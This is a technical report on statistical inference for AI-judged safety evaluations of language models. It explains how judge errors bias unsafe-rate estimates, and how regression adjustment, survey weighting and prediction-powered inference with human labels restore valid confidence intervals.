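# Misspecified linear working models and valid inference from AI-judged safety evaluations

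## What an AI-judged safety evaluation estimates

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model responds in a way it should not, for instance by giving usable help to somebody planning a crime. The evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, sorts the responses into safe and unsafe, and reports the unsafe share or, just as often, the safe share. Reading thousands of responses for every new model takes a lot of human time, so evaluators often use a second AI model, the judge, to sort them. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a catalogue page from a Stanford lab, describes a typical set-up in which 81 models receive 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical or biological harm, and a classifier marks each reply safe or unsafe. eWeek reported in 2025 that OpenAI's public hub for safety scores used an "autograder" in the same way.

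The result is a percentage, often with a margin of error. When an AI judges the responses, this margin can be a badly misleading guide to the true figure, and collecting more responses does not fix that. Most readers will treat it like the margin on an opinion poll and assume that the true figure probably lies inside it.

### The target

Statistical work on AI judges mostly defines the truth as what human raters would say. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats the verdict humans would reach on each response as its true label, and estimates the average of those verdicts. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimates the same quantity. In this report, a human label is the verdict of human raters on a response, and a judge label is an AI judge's verdict on the same response.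 The unsafe rate, written θ, is the share of responses in the target population that human raters would label unsafe. The definition says "would" because raters never see most of the responses. Treating the raters as right is a convention, since people disagree about borderline answers, but the judge's errors can't be defined without some such convention.

The unsafe rate also depends on the population of conversations. OpenAI built the main benchmark in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around conversations that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. HarmBench has two versions. One leaderboard gives the model the harmful requests directly, while the original evaluation wraps them in 16 attack methods and uses a different judge. The two versions estimate different unsafe rates for the same model, and neither is its rate in ordinary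 use.

Evaluators usually have two datasets. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large set of responses with only judge labels (the judged set) and a much smaller set with both human and judge labels (the labelled sample). Many evaluations report a number from the judged set alone.

### How the judge's errors add up

Two numbers describe a yes-or-no judge. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge flags. Specificity, q₀, is the share of truly safe responses that it passes. (The positive class here is "unsafe", whereas Lee and colleagues use "correct"; the algebra is the same.) A designer can raise one by accepting a lower value of the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls the company's grading of harmful requests "deliberately conservative" and reports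 that many flagged answers actively discouraged drug use but gave procedural detail. Whether such a flag is an error depends on what the human raters would have said, which is another reason to define the target first.

Suppose a seemingly accurate judge flags 90% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones. If an evaluator runs it on 10,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe, it will flag on average 90 unsafe responses and 495 safe ones. The evaluator will then report an unsafe rate of about 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate of 1%, and roughly 85% of the flags will be false. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents errors by real safety judges, measured against human labels.

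The general formula adds the correct flags to the false ones:

expected judge rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, puts the consequence plainly: the raw judge rate estimates the probability that the judge says yes, which is a different quantity from θ. The gap between an estimator's expected value and its target is its bias. Subtracting θ from the formula gives

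bias = (1 − q₀) − (2 − q₀ − q₁)θ

In the example the bias is 0.05 − 0.15θ, or 4.85 percentage points at θ = 1%. It falls as the true rate rises and changes sign at

θ = (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁)

which here is 0.05/0.15, or one third. Below that rate the judge overstates the danger, because there are so many safe responses to flag by mistake. Above it the missed unsafe responses outweigh the false flags, and the judge understates. Lee and colleagues derive this threshold and point out that the raw rate is right for every θ only if the judge is perfect. An imperfect judge can still be right at the one value where its errors cancel, but an evaluator would have to know θ already to know that this had happened.

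Well-trained models mostly have low true rates of unsafe responses, and in that range the judge rate poorly reflects the true rate. A model with no unsafe responses would still have an expected judge rate of 5%. If developers cut the true rate in half, from 1% to 0.5%, the expected judge rate would fall from 5.85% to 5.43%, a relative drop of only about 7%.

### Why a larger judged set does not help

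The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from its expected value over repeated studies. For a proportion p computed from n independent responses, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 5.85% and n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.23 percentage points, and the textbook 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about 5.4% to 6.3%. This calculation correctly describes how much the judge's rate would vary if the evaluator drew another 10,000 responses and used the same judge. It does not account for the judge's systematic errors, which would recur in every draw.

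Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. The table gives the interval when the judge's rate equals its expected value, and the coverage for the true rate of 1%.

| Responses judged | 95% interval | Coverage of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3% to 10.4% | about 46% |
| 1,000 | 4.4% to 7.3% | practically zero |
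| 10,000 | 5.4% to 6.3% | practically zero |
| 1,000,000 | 5.80% to 5.90% | practically zero |

Coverage gets worse as the sample grows. In the smallest study, the interval contains the true value almost half the time, but only because it is so wide. With a million judge labels, the estimate is precise to within a twentieth of a percentage point, but it is centered on the wrong value.

Statisticians say an estimate allows root-n inference if its error shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size N, so that four times the data halve the error, and if that error is roughly normal, so that standard intervals have their stated coverage. In Chen and colleagues' formal version, √N times the difference between estimate and truth converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed variance. The judge's raw rate meets this condition as an estimate of the expected judge rate,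 but not as an estimate of θ, because its bias stays constant while the standard error shrinks. In the example, the bias is about 21 standard errors at 10,000 responses and about 207 at a million.

Human labels alone give an unbiased but imprecise estimate. If raters label 500 of the responses, chosen at random, they should find about five unsafe ones. The standard error is 0.44 percentage points and the interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 1.9%, though this is only a rough guide because the normal approximation is poor with five cases. That interval is too wide to tell a decent model from one twice as bad. Prediction-powered inference and error-rate correction combine the human labels with the judge's, using the labelled sample to remove the bias and the judged set to add some precision.

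### Working models

Methods that combine data in this way often rely on a working model, which an analyst uses to compute or improve an estimate without assuming the model is true. The idea comes from survey sampling. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) identifies the defining property of that tradition as validity regardless of how well the model predicts. A poor model may make the estimate less precise, but it should not bias it.

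A model is misspecified if it does not match how the data arise. The textbook example is a straight line fitted to a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose an analyst fits a line to predict the probability that a response is unsafe from its length, and the line starts at 3% and drops by half a percentage point per hundred words. At 1,000 words, the predicted probability is minus 2%. A probability cannot be negative, so the line does not describe the true relationship, although it might still help identify which responses to review.

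Taking the judge label at face value is also a linear working model, and a bad one. It predicts that every flagged response is unsafe and every passed response is safe. In the running example, only about 15% of flagged responses and about 0.1% of passed responses are unsafe. Chen and colleagues note that when both labels are yes-or-no, some straight line always describes the relation exactly, because it only has to pass through two averages, one for flagged responses and one for passed responses. The face-value line therefore has the wrong slope and intercept. Misspecification in the stricter sense, where no line would fit, arises with richer features such as length, topic or a judge's score on a scale.

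### Where AI enters the data

Whether a wrong working model is harmless depends a good deal on what the AI has supplied.

An AI model can be used to predict the outcome. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) used machine-learning models, including language models, to predict people's answers to 83 questions from two large American surveys based on their demographic details. They made predictions for the survey respondents and for the far larger number of people in a census file, who had never been asked the questions. They kept the real answers in the estimate and used the gap between real and predicted answers to measure the average prediction error. Predictions that are too high for everybody therefore do no harm, because the respondents' answers show by how much. The gain in precision depends on how closely the predictions track differences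 in the answers. If they explain 10% of the variation, the survey gains about as much precision as it would from 11% more respondents. For averages, Wei and Zhu found gains of about 7 to 12% with conventional predictors and smaller gains with language models.

AI can also supply the outcome itself. In a judge-only evaluation, the judge label replaces the human label, and the estimate uses no human verdicts. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes such a test for political even-handedness, in which a Claude grader scores the responses to 1,350 pairs of prompts. This differs from Wei and Zhu's design in how the judge label is used, not in the AI. The same label is a predictor if raters check a random sample of responses and the estimate uses what they find, but it is the outcome if nobody checks the responses.

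Finally, AI can generate whole records. Keret and Shojaie (2025), in *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression*, consider an institution that trains a generative model on its private data and gives researchers artificial rows in place of the real ones, so both the features and the outcome are synthetic. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) distinguishes this use from labelling existing texts and warns that simply pooling synthetic rows with real ones often biases the results greatly. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) likewise treats annotation as a related but separate topic. The distinction is easy to get wrong in safety work. In OpenAI's static jailbreak tests, attacker models wrote the adversarial prompts, but the tested model responded to them, so the responses are real observations of its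 behaviour on that set of prompts. In a synthetic record, a generator would have made up both the verdict and the response or its features.

### The question, and which n

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the unsafe rate using a linear working model that is known to be wrong and data that came partly from AI. Can the analyst still get root-n inference for θ, with confidence intervals that cover the human-defined rate at their nominal level?

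The question is incomplete as it stands, because n could mean at least three sample sizes. It could be the number of human labels, typically hundreds, or the number of judged responses, which is 10,000 in the example and easy to raise. With generated data, it could also be the number of synthetic records, which the owner of the generator can make as large as the computing budget allows. Papers differ in which of these they count. Chen and colleagues use N for the judged set and the labelled sample together, and their theorems let both grow in a fixed proportion, so a tenfold increase in N also means ten times as many human labels. Keret and Shojaie use n for the real records behind the generator and m for the synthetic ones, and the "root-n" rate they set out to restore is a rate in n. An evaluator who applies either result to an increase in judged responses or synthetic records alone will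 expect more precision than the theorem guarantees.

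## Theorems for measured outcomes: why a wrong linear model can still give valid intervals

Statisticians answered a version of this question for measured outcomes long before AI judges existed. Lin (2013), in *Agnostic Notes on Regression Adjustments to Experimental Data*, borrows an example from William Cochran's textbook on sampling. A researcher wants to know how large a plant's leaves are on average, in surface area. Weighing a leaf is quick but finding its area is slow, so the researcher weighs every leaf and measures the area of only a small random sample.

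The average area in the sample is an unbiased estimate, but it ignores the weights. If the sampled leaves happen to be lighter than the average leaf on the plant, they are probably smaller too, and the estimate should go up a little. Cochran's regression estimator makes this correction with a straight line:

estimate = ȳₛ + β(z̄ − z̄ₛ)

Here ȳₛ and z̄ₛ are the average area and weight in the sample, z̄ is the average weight of all the leaves, and β is the slope of the line. The line is a working model and is probably wrong, since a heavy leaf may be thicker as well as larger. The interval is still valid in a large sample.

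### Why the wrong slope does no damage

Suppose first that the researcher fixes β before drawing the sample, perhaps by guessing. The estimate is then the sample average of the adjusted values y − β(z − z̄). Over the whole plant the deviations z − z̄ average zero, so the adjusted values have the same mean as the areas themselves. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any β, including a silly guess, and only its variance depends on the slope. With N leaves on the plant and n of them measured,

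variance = (N − n)/(N − 1) × 1/n × the average over all N leaves of [(y − ȳ) − β(z − z̄)]²

The last factor is exactly what least squares minimises. The best β is thus the slope that an analyst would get by regressing area on weight across the entire plant, the population least-squares slope:

β* = Σ(z − z̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(z − z̄)²

Setting β to zero gives the plain sample mean. Because β* minimises the variance over all slopes, including zero, the variance at β* can't exceed that of the plain mean, and it is smaller unless area and weight are uncorrelated. The variance at β* is 1 − ρ² times the variance of the plain mean, where ρ is the correlation between area and weight. A guessed slope also gives a lower variance than the plain mean if it lies between zero and twice β*, and a higher variance if it lies outside that range.

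Nobody knows β*, because computing it would take all the areas. The researcher has to use the slope from the sample, β̂, which changes the estimate by

(β̂ − β*)(z̄ − z̄ₛ)

Both factors are sampling errors of order 1/√n, so their product is of order 1/n. If we ignore units and constants, 100 measured leaves give an estimation error of about 0.1 and an extra error of about 0.01 from estimating the slope. With 10,000 leaves, they are about 0.01 and 0.0001. In a large enough sample, the computable estimator is practically as precise as the ideal one.

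This argument never assumes that area is linear in weight. Any curvature ends up in the residuals, which makes the estimate less precise than it would be with a better model. The same holds for the line that predicts an unsafe probability of minus 2% for a 1,000-word response. Suppose an evaluator has the lengths of all 10,000 responses and human labels for a random 500. The evaluator uses the line only to correct for the difference in average length between the labelled responses and the full set. If the labelled responses are 20 words shorter on average, the correction is minus 0.1 percentage points, and the evaluator never uses the impossible prediction.

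The variance depends much more on the number of units measured than on the population size N, which appears only in the first factor of the formula. With 500 measured units, that factor is 0.95 for a population of 10,000 and 0.9995 for a population of a million. Reducing the error therefore requires measuring more leaves, not just weighing more of them.

### Freedman's objections

An experiment amounts to two leaf problems on the same plant. In the model that Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923, each of n subjects has two potential outcomes, a under treatment A and b under treatment B. The experimenter randomly assigns n_A subjects to A and the rest to B, and observes a for the first group and b for the second. The target is the average treatment effect, ā − b̄. The potential outcomes are fixed, and only the assignment is random. Group A is therefore a random sample of the subjects for estimating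 ā, and group B is one for estimating b̄, just as the measured leaves are a random sample of the plant's leaves. Covariates (characteristics that the treatment does not affect) correspond to the leaf weights.

Researchers traditionally adjust by regressing the outcome on a treatment indicator and the covariates, and use the indicator's coefficient as the estimated effect. Freedman (2008), in *On Regression Adjustments in Experiments with Several Treatments*, objected that randomisation does not justify the regression model. Under the model, each treatment adds the same amount to everyone's outcome, whereas in Neyman's setting the effects can vary between subjects. Freedman showed that this causes three problems.

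Adjustment can make the estimate less precise, however large the experiment is. The usual standard error can also be too large or too small. In one of Freedman's examples, with three treatments, the true variance of the comparison between A and C is 6/n in large samples, but the regression formula gives 8/n. If the outcomes under treatment B become less variable, the formula gives 5/n while the true variance stays at 6/n, even though B has no part in the comparison. A nominal 95% interval would cover the truth about 98% of the time in the first case and about 93% in the second. The adjusted estimate also has a bias of order 1/n, except under special conditions such as groups of equal size with a constant effect.

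### Lin's replies

The leaf argument suggests repairing the loss of precision by using the best slope for each group's outcomes, where the traditional regression uses one slope for both. In Lin's illustration, the slope is 10 for outcomes under A and 2 for outcomes under B. With groups of equal size, the common slope is about 6. If group A's average covariate is one unit below the overall average, group B's is one unit above. The ideal correction then adds 10 to A's mean and subtracts 2 from B's, which raises the difference between them by 12. The common slope adds 6 to A's mean and subtracts 6 from B's, which also raises the difference by 12.

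The errors no longer cancel when group A is nine times as large as B. The common slope is then 9.2 because most of the data come from A, but B's average is nine units from the overall average, so B needs most of the correction. The ideal total is 10 + 18 = 28, but the traditional regression gives 9.2 + 82.8 = 92. Such designs occur in practice, for example when a developer tries a new model version on a tenth of the prompts.

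Lin's estimator fits a separate slope in each group. The analyst regresses the outcome on the treatment indicator T, the covariates z, and the interaction T(z − z̄), and again takes the coefficient on T. Fitting a separate line in each group and subtracting the two regression estimates gives the same number. Lin tested the estimator in a simulation of 1,000 subjects. Their outcomes depend exponentially on the covariate, with slopes of opposite sign in the two groups, so a straight line is badly wrong. The table gives the standard deviation of each estimate over 40,000 random assignments.

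| Share assigned to A | No adjustment | One common slope | Separate slopes (Lin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.093 | 0.171 | 0.081 |
| 60% | 0.049 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| 50% | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 40% | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| 25% | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.099 |

The common slope raises the standard deviation in every design except the balanced one, and nearly doubles it at 75%. Separate slopes reduce the standard deviation or make practically no difference. At 60% they gain nothing because the corrections to the two means nearly cancel in this example. The largest estimated bias of Lin's estimator is 0.006, which is small compared with the standard deviations.

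The general result needs three conditions on an imaginary sequence of ever larger experiments, with a fixed number of covariates.

1. The averages of a⁴, b⁴ and the fourth power of each covariate stay below some bound, so that a few extreme subjects can't dominate.
2. The averages, squares and cross-products of outcomes and covariates settle down to finite limits, and no covariate is in the limit a linear combination of the others.
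3. The share assigned to A converges to a number p strictly between 0 and 1.

The conditions do not include linearity. For yes-or-no outcomes, the first condition restricts only the covariates, since a⁴ is at most 1. An evaluator who adjusts for prompt length might therefore worry about a few prompts that contain an entire book, and cap the length or take its logarithm.

Now let a* and b* be the residuals from the population least-squares lines for the two potential outcomes. Under the three conditions, Lin's Theorem 1 gives

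√n × (estimate − true effect) → Normal(0, V)

V = (1 − p)/p × σ²(a*) + p/(1 − p) × σ²(b*) + 2σ(a*, b*)

where σ² stands for a limiting variance and σ(a*, b*) for a limiting covariance. This is root-n inference for the true effect. The quality of the line affects V, through the size of the residuals, but not the centre of the distribution. V is never larger than the corresponding variance without adjustment.

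### The sandwich standard error and its limits

A confidence interval also needs an estimate of V. The textbook regression formula assumes that the residuals have the same spread for every subject. With yes-or-no outcomes this is practically never true, because an outcome with probability 1% has a variance of about 0.01 and one with probability 20% a variance of 0.16. The Huber–White sandwich estimator drops the assumption and uses each subject's own squared residual, ê²:

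(X′X)⁻¹ X′ diag(ê₁², …, êₙ²) X (X′X)⁻¹

X is the table of regressors, and the sandwich variance is named for the two outer factors that enclose the middle one. For Lin's regression, n times the sandwich variance converges to σ²(a*)/p + σ²(b*)/(1 − p). Subtracting V leaves the variance of a* − b*, which can't be negative, so the intervals are valid but can be too wide. Some excess width is hard to avoid because V includes the covariance between outcomes under A and outcomes under B, and nobody observes both for the same subject.

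Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan (2025), in *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments*, warn that the sandwich formula for Lin's regression may underestimate the variance if the subjects are a sample from a larger population to which the results are meant to generalise. The regression centres the covariates at their sample average and treats that average as fixed, although it would differ in another sample. The omitted variance matters only if the effect varies with the covariates. Safety evaluators usually mean their prompts to represent a larger population, so they should include this variance.

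Lin argues that small-sample bias soon becomes negligible because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In data from a Canadian college experiment, with 58 men in one group and 99 in the other, the estimated bias was 0.0002 grade points against a standard error of 0.146. Lin also re-randomised these men 250,000 times under the assumption of no effect, and the various 95% intervals covered the truth between 94.4% and 95.1% of the time. However, college grades are an easier case because their distribution is roughly symmetric. At an unsafe rate of 1%, a group of 99 would contain about one unsafe response on average, so large-sample theorems would be of little use.

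Having many covariates causes a different problem. *Unbiased Regression-Adjusted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) says that Lin's regression may be unstable in moderate samples, because the interactions add regressors and can give a few observations great influence. It proposes predicting each subject's outcome from a regression that is fitted without that subject and penalizes large coefficients. *Neumann-series corrections for regression adjustment in randomized experiments* (2025) cautions that theory assuming a fixed number of covariates may not describe experiments with many. An evaluator who has a thousand prompts per group and represents each prompt by a thousand numbers from a language model is well outside Lin's conditions.

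Lin keeps one of Freedman's recommendations, to report the unadjusted difference in means first. An analyst who tries several sets of covariates can choose the one that gives the most welcome answer, but the unadjusted difference has no covariates to choose.

### Surveys with unequal chances

So far every unit has had the same chance of selection. Survey designers often vary these chances deliberately, and an evaluator might also want to, by sending raters a larger share of the responses that look suspicious. The plain average of the labelled sample is then badly biased, but weighting each unit by the inverse of its selection probability removes the bias. If response i enters the sample with probability πᵢ, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the population total is the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the sample. Each response contributes yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and zero otherwise, so its expected contribution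 is yᵢ, and the estimate is unbiased without any model.

The judge in the running example flags 585 of 10,000 responses, of which 90 are unsafe, and passes 9,415, of which 10 are unsafe. Suppose raters read 200 flagged responses and 300 passed ones, chosen at random within each group. They should find about 31 unsafe responses, or 6.2% of what they read. Weighting each flagged response by 585/200 and each passed one by 9,415/300 makes the expected estimate equal the true rate, 1%. The standard error is about 0.21 percentage points, half what it would be if all 500 responses were drawn with equal probability.

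Weighting can't correct for responses that have no chance of selection, which is why labelling only the flagged responses doesn't work. Very large weights are also a problem. In this design, about 72% of samples will include none of the ten unsafe responses that the judge passed. The estimate is then around 0.9%, and its computed standard error is too small because the sample contains none of the missed cases. Each missed case that is sampled counts for 31 responses and raises the estimate by 0.31 points.

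The generalized regression estimator combines these weights with a working model. Rao (2011), in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*, writes it for a population total as

Ŷ + B̂′(X − X̂)

Ŷ and X̂ are the inverse-probability-weighted estimates of the totals of the outcome and the features, X holds the true totals of the features, and B̂ is the vector of slopes from a weighted regression in the sample. The estimator extends the leaf formula to unequal selection chances and several features. Equivalently, the analyst adds up the model's predictions for the whole population and adds the weighted residuals from the sample. The estimator is design-consistent, meaning it converges to the true total under repeated sampling whether or not the working model holds, provided X is exact. With judge labels as the predictions, it becomes prediction-powered inference,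 according to *PPI is the Difference Estimator*.

Ferreira (2025), in *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics*, points out that the estimator needs the features of individual units only within the sample; totals are enough for the rest of the population. The estimator works by reweighting the sample, and a drawback is that some of the weights may be negative. Ferreira also explains why a model fitted to the whole population often gives subgroup estimates about as imprecise as those that ignore the features. An evaluator who wants a separate unsafe rate for chemical-weapons prompts would probably need a separate regression for those prompts and enough labels to fit it.

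Design consistency is again a large-sample property, and the working model affects how large the sample must be. Rao cites a case in which the true relation was quadratic and the feature highly skewed. Intervals based on a straight line had poor coverage even in fairly large samples, because the residuals were skewed too, while intervals based on a quadratic did well. Unsafe responses are rare, and the residuals of a rare yes-or-no outcome are nearly always skewed. For safety evaluations, skewed residuals therefore seem a more pressing worry than misspecification itself.

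### Randomisation and a measured outcome

The experimental and survey results rest on the same cancellation. Bai and colleagues present it in a form that makes the ingredients easy to see. Let D be 1 if a subject receives treatment A and 0 otherwise, let π be the probability of receiving it, let Y be the measured outcome, and let m(X) be a prediction of Y from the covariates. Consider the average of

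m(X) + D(Y − m(X))/π

The prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Because the assignment is random, D averages π regardless of X, so Dm(X)/π has the same average as m(X), and the two cancel. This leaves the average of DY/π, which is the mean outcome if everybody received A. The function m could be a straight line, a neural network or a table of arbitrary numbers fixed in advance. With a least-squares line from each group, this construction gives Lin's estimator.

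Y appears only once, and no other term cancels an error in it. The proof also requires the correct π, which is known in an experiment but has to be guessed when raters choose for themselves what to read. The linear model can be wrong in these theorems because they rely only on random selection and measured outcomes. The n in root-n is the number of subjects with measured outcomes.

*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that filling in unmeasured outcomes with uncorrected predictions can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. It re-analyses two survey experiments, each with 600 people, on whether people choose differently when an option is the default. A language model predicted each person's choice from a long personal profile. In the organ donation experiment, the measured difference was 0.04 with a standard error of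 0.040. A "digital twin" analysis, which filled in each person's unseen outcome with the uncorrected prediction, gave −0.28 with a standard error of 0.029. In the green energy experiment, the measured effect was 0.25 and the digital twin estimate was −0.20. Both digital twin estimates had smaller standard errors than the measured ones.

Using the same predictions as covariates in a regression reduced the variance by 2% for organ donation, where their correlation with the real choices was about 0.13, and by 14% for green energy, where it was about 0.37. These reductions are close to what the 1 − ρ² formula implies. Fixing the slope at 1, which corrects the predictions' average error but does not rescale them, increased the variance by 36% for organ donation and 8% for green energy. These increases fit the leaf argument, in which a fixed slope increases the variance once it exceeds twice the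 best slope.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a model is safer than the old one. It randomly splits 2,000 prompts between the two versions, 1,000 each, and has human raters label all the responses. (It could also run both versions on every prompt and, if rating is the expensive part, have raters read only one of the two responses, chosen at random.) The prompts are the subjects, the versions are the treatments, and the human label is the outcome. If raters label 4% of the old version's responses unsafe and 2% of the new version's, the difference in means has a standard error of about 0.76 percentage points.

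Covariates may include the prompt's topic, length and language, and whether it contains a known jailbreak. They may also include an AI model's forecast of how likely the prompt is to draw an unsafe response, if the model sees only the prompt. Arbour and colleagues recommend keeping this forecast as a probability instead of rounding it to yes or no, since rounding discards information. The gain in precision from using a forecast is likely to be small. A forecast as good as the one for green energy would reduce the standard error to about 0.71 points.

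Past outcomes may reduce the variance more. Arbour and colleagues drew a random sample of 5,000 users from those who entered a 13.2-million-user experiment on an online platform on its first day. In this sample, adjusting for each user's earlier value of the outcome cut the variance by 15.5%, adjusting for a language model's forecast cut it by 1.3%, and adjusting for both cut it by 16.4%. In a safety evaluation, the counterpart to the earlier value would be the verdict on an earlier model's response to the same prompt. That verdict could even come from an AI judge, because neither model version being tested can influence what an earlier model wrote.

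The judge's score of the response under test breaks the rule that treatment must not affect the covariates, because the score depends on which version wrote the response. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) says that conditioning on such variables tends to "control-away" part of the effect. *Negative Control Outcome Adjustment in Early-Phase Randomized Trials* (2024) argues that a variable recorded after the intervention is still acceptable if the intervention doesn't affect it. For example, an assistant can label the prompts by topic a week after the test, as long as it doesn't look at the responses.

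The damage is easy to calculate. Let the judge flag 90% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones from either version. It flags 8.4% of the old version's responses and 6.7% of the new one's, a difference of −1.7 points. In a regression of the human label on the version and the judge label, the slope on the judge label comes out at about 0.35, and the coefficient on the version is

−2.0 − 0.35 × (−1.7) = −1.4 points

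The true improvement is 2 points, and the regression attributes the remaining 0.6 to the judge label. Adding Lin's interactions also gives an estimate of about −1.4. A larger test narrows the interval around the wrong number. A better judge increases the bias, and a perfect one would reduce the estimated improvement to zero, because its label would fully account for the human label.

Using the judge label as the outcome fails in another way. Each prompt now has two potential judge verdicts, and the theorem's conditions can hold for them as well as for human labels. Lin's estimator then gives a valid interval for the difference in judge rates, −1.7 points, but that difference can differ from the human-defined effect. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* gives the error when there are no human labels: the average of human label minus judge label for the old version, minus the same average for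 the new one. In the example this is −4.4 − (−4.7) = 0.3 points, which is tolerable. But suppose the new version explains its refusals at greater length and the judge wrongly flags 7% of its safe responses instead of 5%. The judge's rate for the new version rises to about 8.7%, so it appears slightly more dangerous than the old one, although its true unsafe rate is half as high.

The judge's score of a response has a legitimate use when some human labels are missing. *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) notes that variables measured after treatment generally can't improve the main analysis of a trial with complete outcomes, but can help in an interim analysis, when some outcomes aren't yet available. If raters read a random fraction of each version's responses, the remaining outcomes are missing by design. The responses to label are then chosen at random,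 and that choice doesn't affect the judge's scores. Within each version, the score can therefore be used in the same way as the leaf's weight.

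## Theorems for judge labels corrected by human labels

Cochran's leaf problem turns into a safety evaluation if the judge label stands in for the leaf's weight and the human label for its area. The evaluator has a cheap measurement of every response and an expensive one for a random few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a general method for such data, which takes a very simple form when the target is an average. Write Y for the human label and Ŷ for the judge label, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Let N be the size of the judged set and n the size of the labelled sample. The prediction-powered (PPI) estimate of the unsafe rate is

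estimate = average of Ŷ over the judged set + average of (Y − Ŷ) over the labelled sample

The average of Ŷ is the raw judge rate. The rectifier, which is the average of Y − Ŷ, measures the judge's average error on the responses that people have labeled.

Suppose the judge in the running example flags 5.85% of 10,000 responses. In a labelled sample of 500, raters call 6 responses unsafe (1.2%) and the judge flags 32 (6.4%). The rectifier is 1.2 − 6.4 = −5.2 percentage points, and the estimate is 5.85 − 5.2 = 0.65%.

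### Why any judge will do

The estimate is unbiased, and the proof takes two lines:

E[average of Ŷ over the judged set] = E[Ŷ]

E[average of (Y − Ŷ) over the labelled sample] = E[Y] − E[Ŷ]

The sum is E[Y], which is θ. The derivation does not depend on the judge's accuracy, so the result holds even for a judge that labels responses at random.

E[Ŷ] cancels only if it is the same number in both lines, so the labelled sample has to come from the same population as the judged set. Choosing the labelled responses at random guarantees this. If raters read mostly responses that users complained about, the rectifier measures the judge's error on those responses, which may be quite different from its error on the others.

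If the two sets are independent draws, the variance of the estimate is

Var(Ŷ)/N + Var(Y − Ŷ)/n

The standard error for the 95% interval is the square root of this quantity, with both variances computed from the data. Judge labels cost little, so the evaluator can collect enough of them to make the first term as small as they like. The second term shrinks only when people label more responses. The n in root-n is therefore the number of human labels, just as it was the number of measured leaves.

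### A judge fitted to the labelled sample

The proof also requires a judge that does not depend on the labelled sample. If an engineer fine-tunes the judge on the 500 labelled responses until it reproduces all 500 human labels, the rectifier and its estimated variance are both exactly zero. The estimate then equals the raw judge rate, with all of its bias and a very narrow interval. A milder form of the same problem arises when an evaluator tries twenty judge prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the 500 labels.

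*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses every label both to train a judge and to compute the rectifier, instead of splitting the labels between the two. With 500 labels and ten folds of 50, the evaluator trains ten judges, each on the 450 labels outside one fold. All ten judges score the judged set, and the average of their scores replaces the raw judge rate. For each labelled response in the rectifier, the evaluator uses the score from the judge that did not train on that response. The two-line proof then applies to each fold. When used to estimate the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015 from satellite images and a few hundred field visits, this cross-fitting gave narrower intervals than either splitting the labels or ignoring the images.

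*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes cross-fitting as a way to prevent label leakage. After training, the held-out responses are still a fresh random sample. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) proves that the cross-fitted estimate is exactly unbiased, and that the usual 95% interval is valid in large samples if the fitted predictors converge to a fixed limit. It also gives conditions under which an evaluator can skip cross-fitting, which limit either the complexity of the predictors or how much small changes in the data can change the fitted predictor.

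The settling-down condition may not hold in safety work. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) states a version that requires the judges from different folds to become practically identical as n grows. If only five of the 500 responses are unsafe, leaving out a fold can easily remove one or two of those five. Judges made by lightly adjusting a large existing model might still be nearly the same across folds, but classifiers trained from scratch probably would not.

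### The tuning weight is a slope

Untuned PPI is valid in the running example, but it uses the labels poorly. About 25 of the 500 labelled responses will be false flags, and this number varies by about five between samples, which moves the rectifier by one percentage point. The standard error is 1.0 points, against 0.44 for the average of the human labels alone, so PPI with 500 human labels is only as precise as a simple average of about 97. Roughly 15% of studies would report a negative unsafe rate.

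Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that controls how much the judge labels count:

estimate = average of Y over the labelled sample + λ × (average of Ŷ over the judged set − average of Ŷ over the labelled sample)

This is the leaf formula with λ as the slope. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives untuned PPI. Like a guessed slope in the leaf problem, any λ chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The variance is smallest at

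λ* = Cov(Y, Ŷ) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(Ŷ)]

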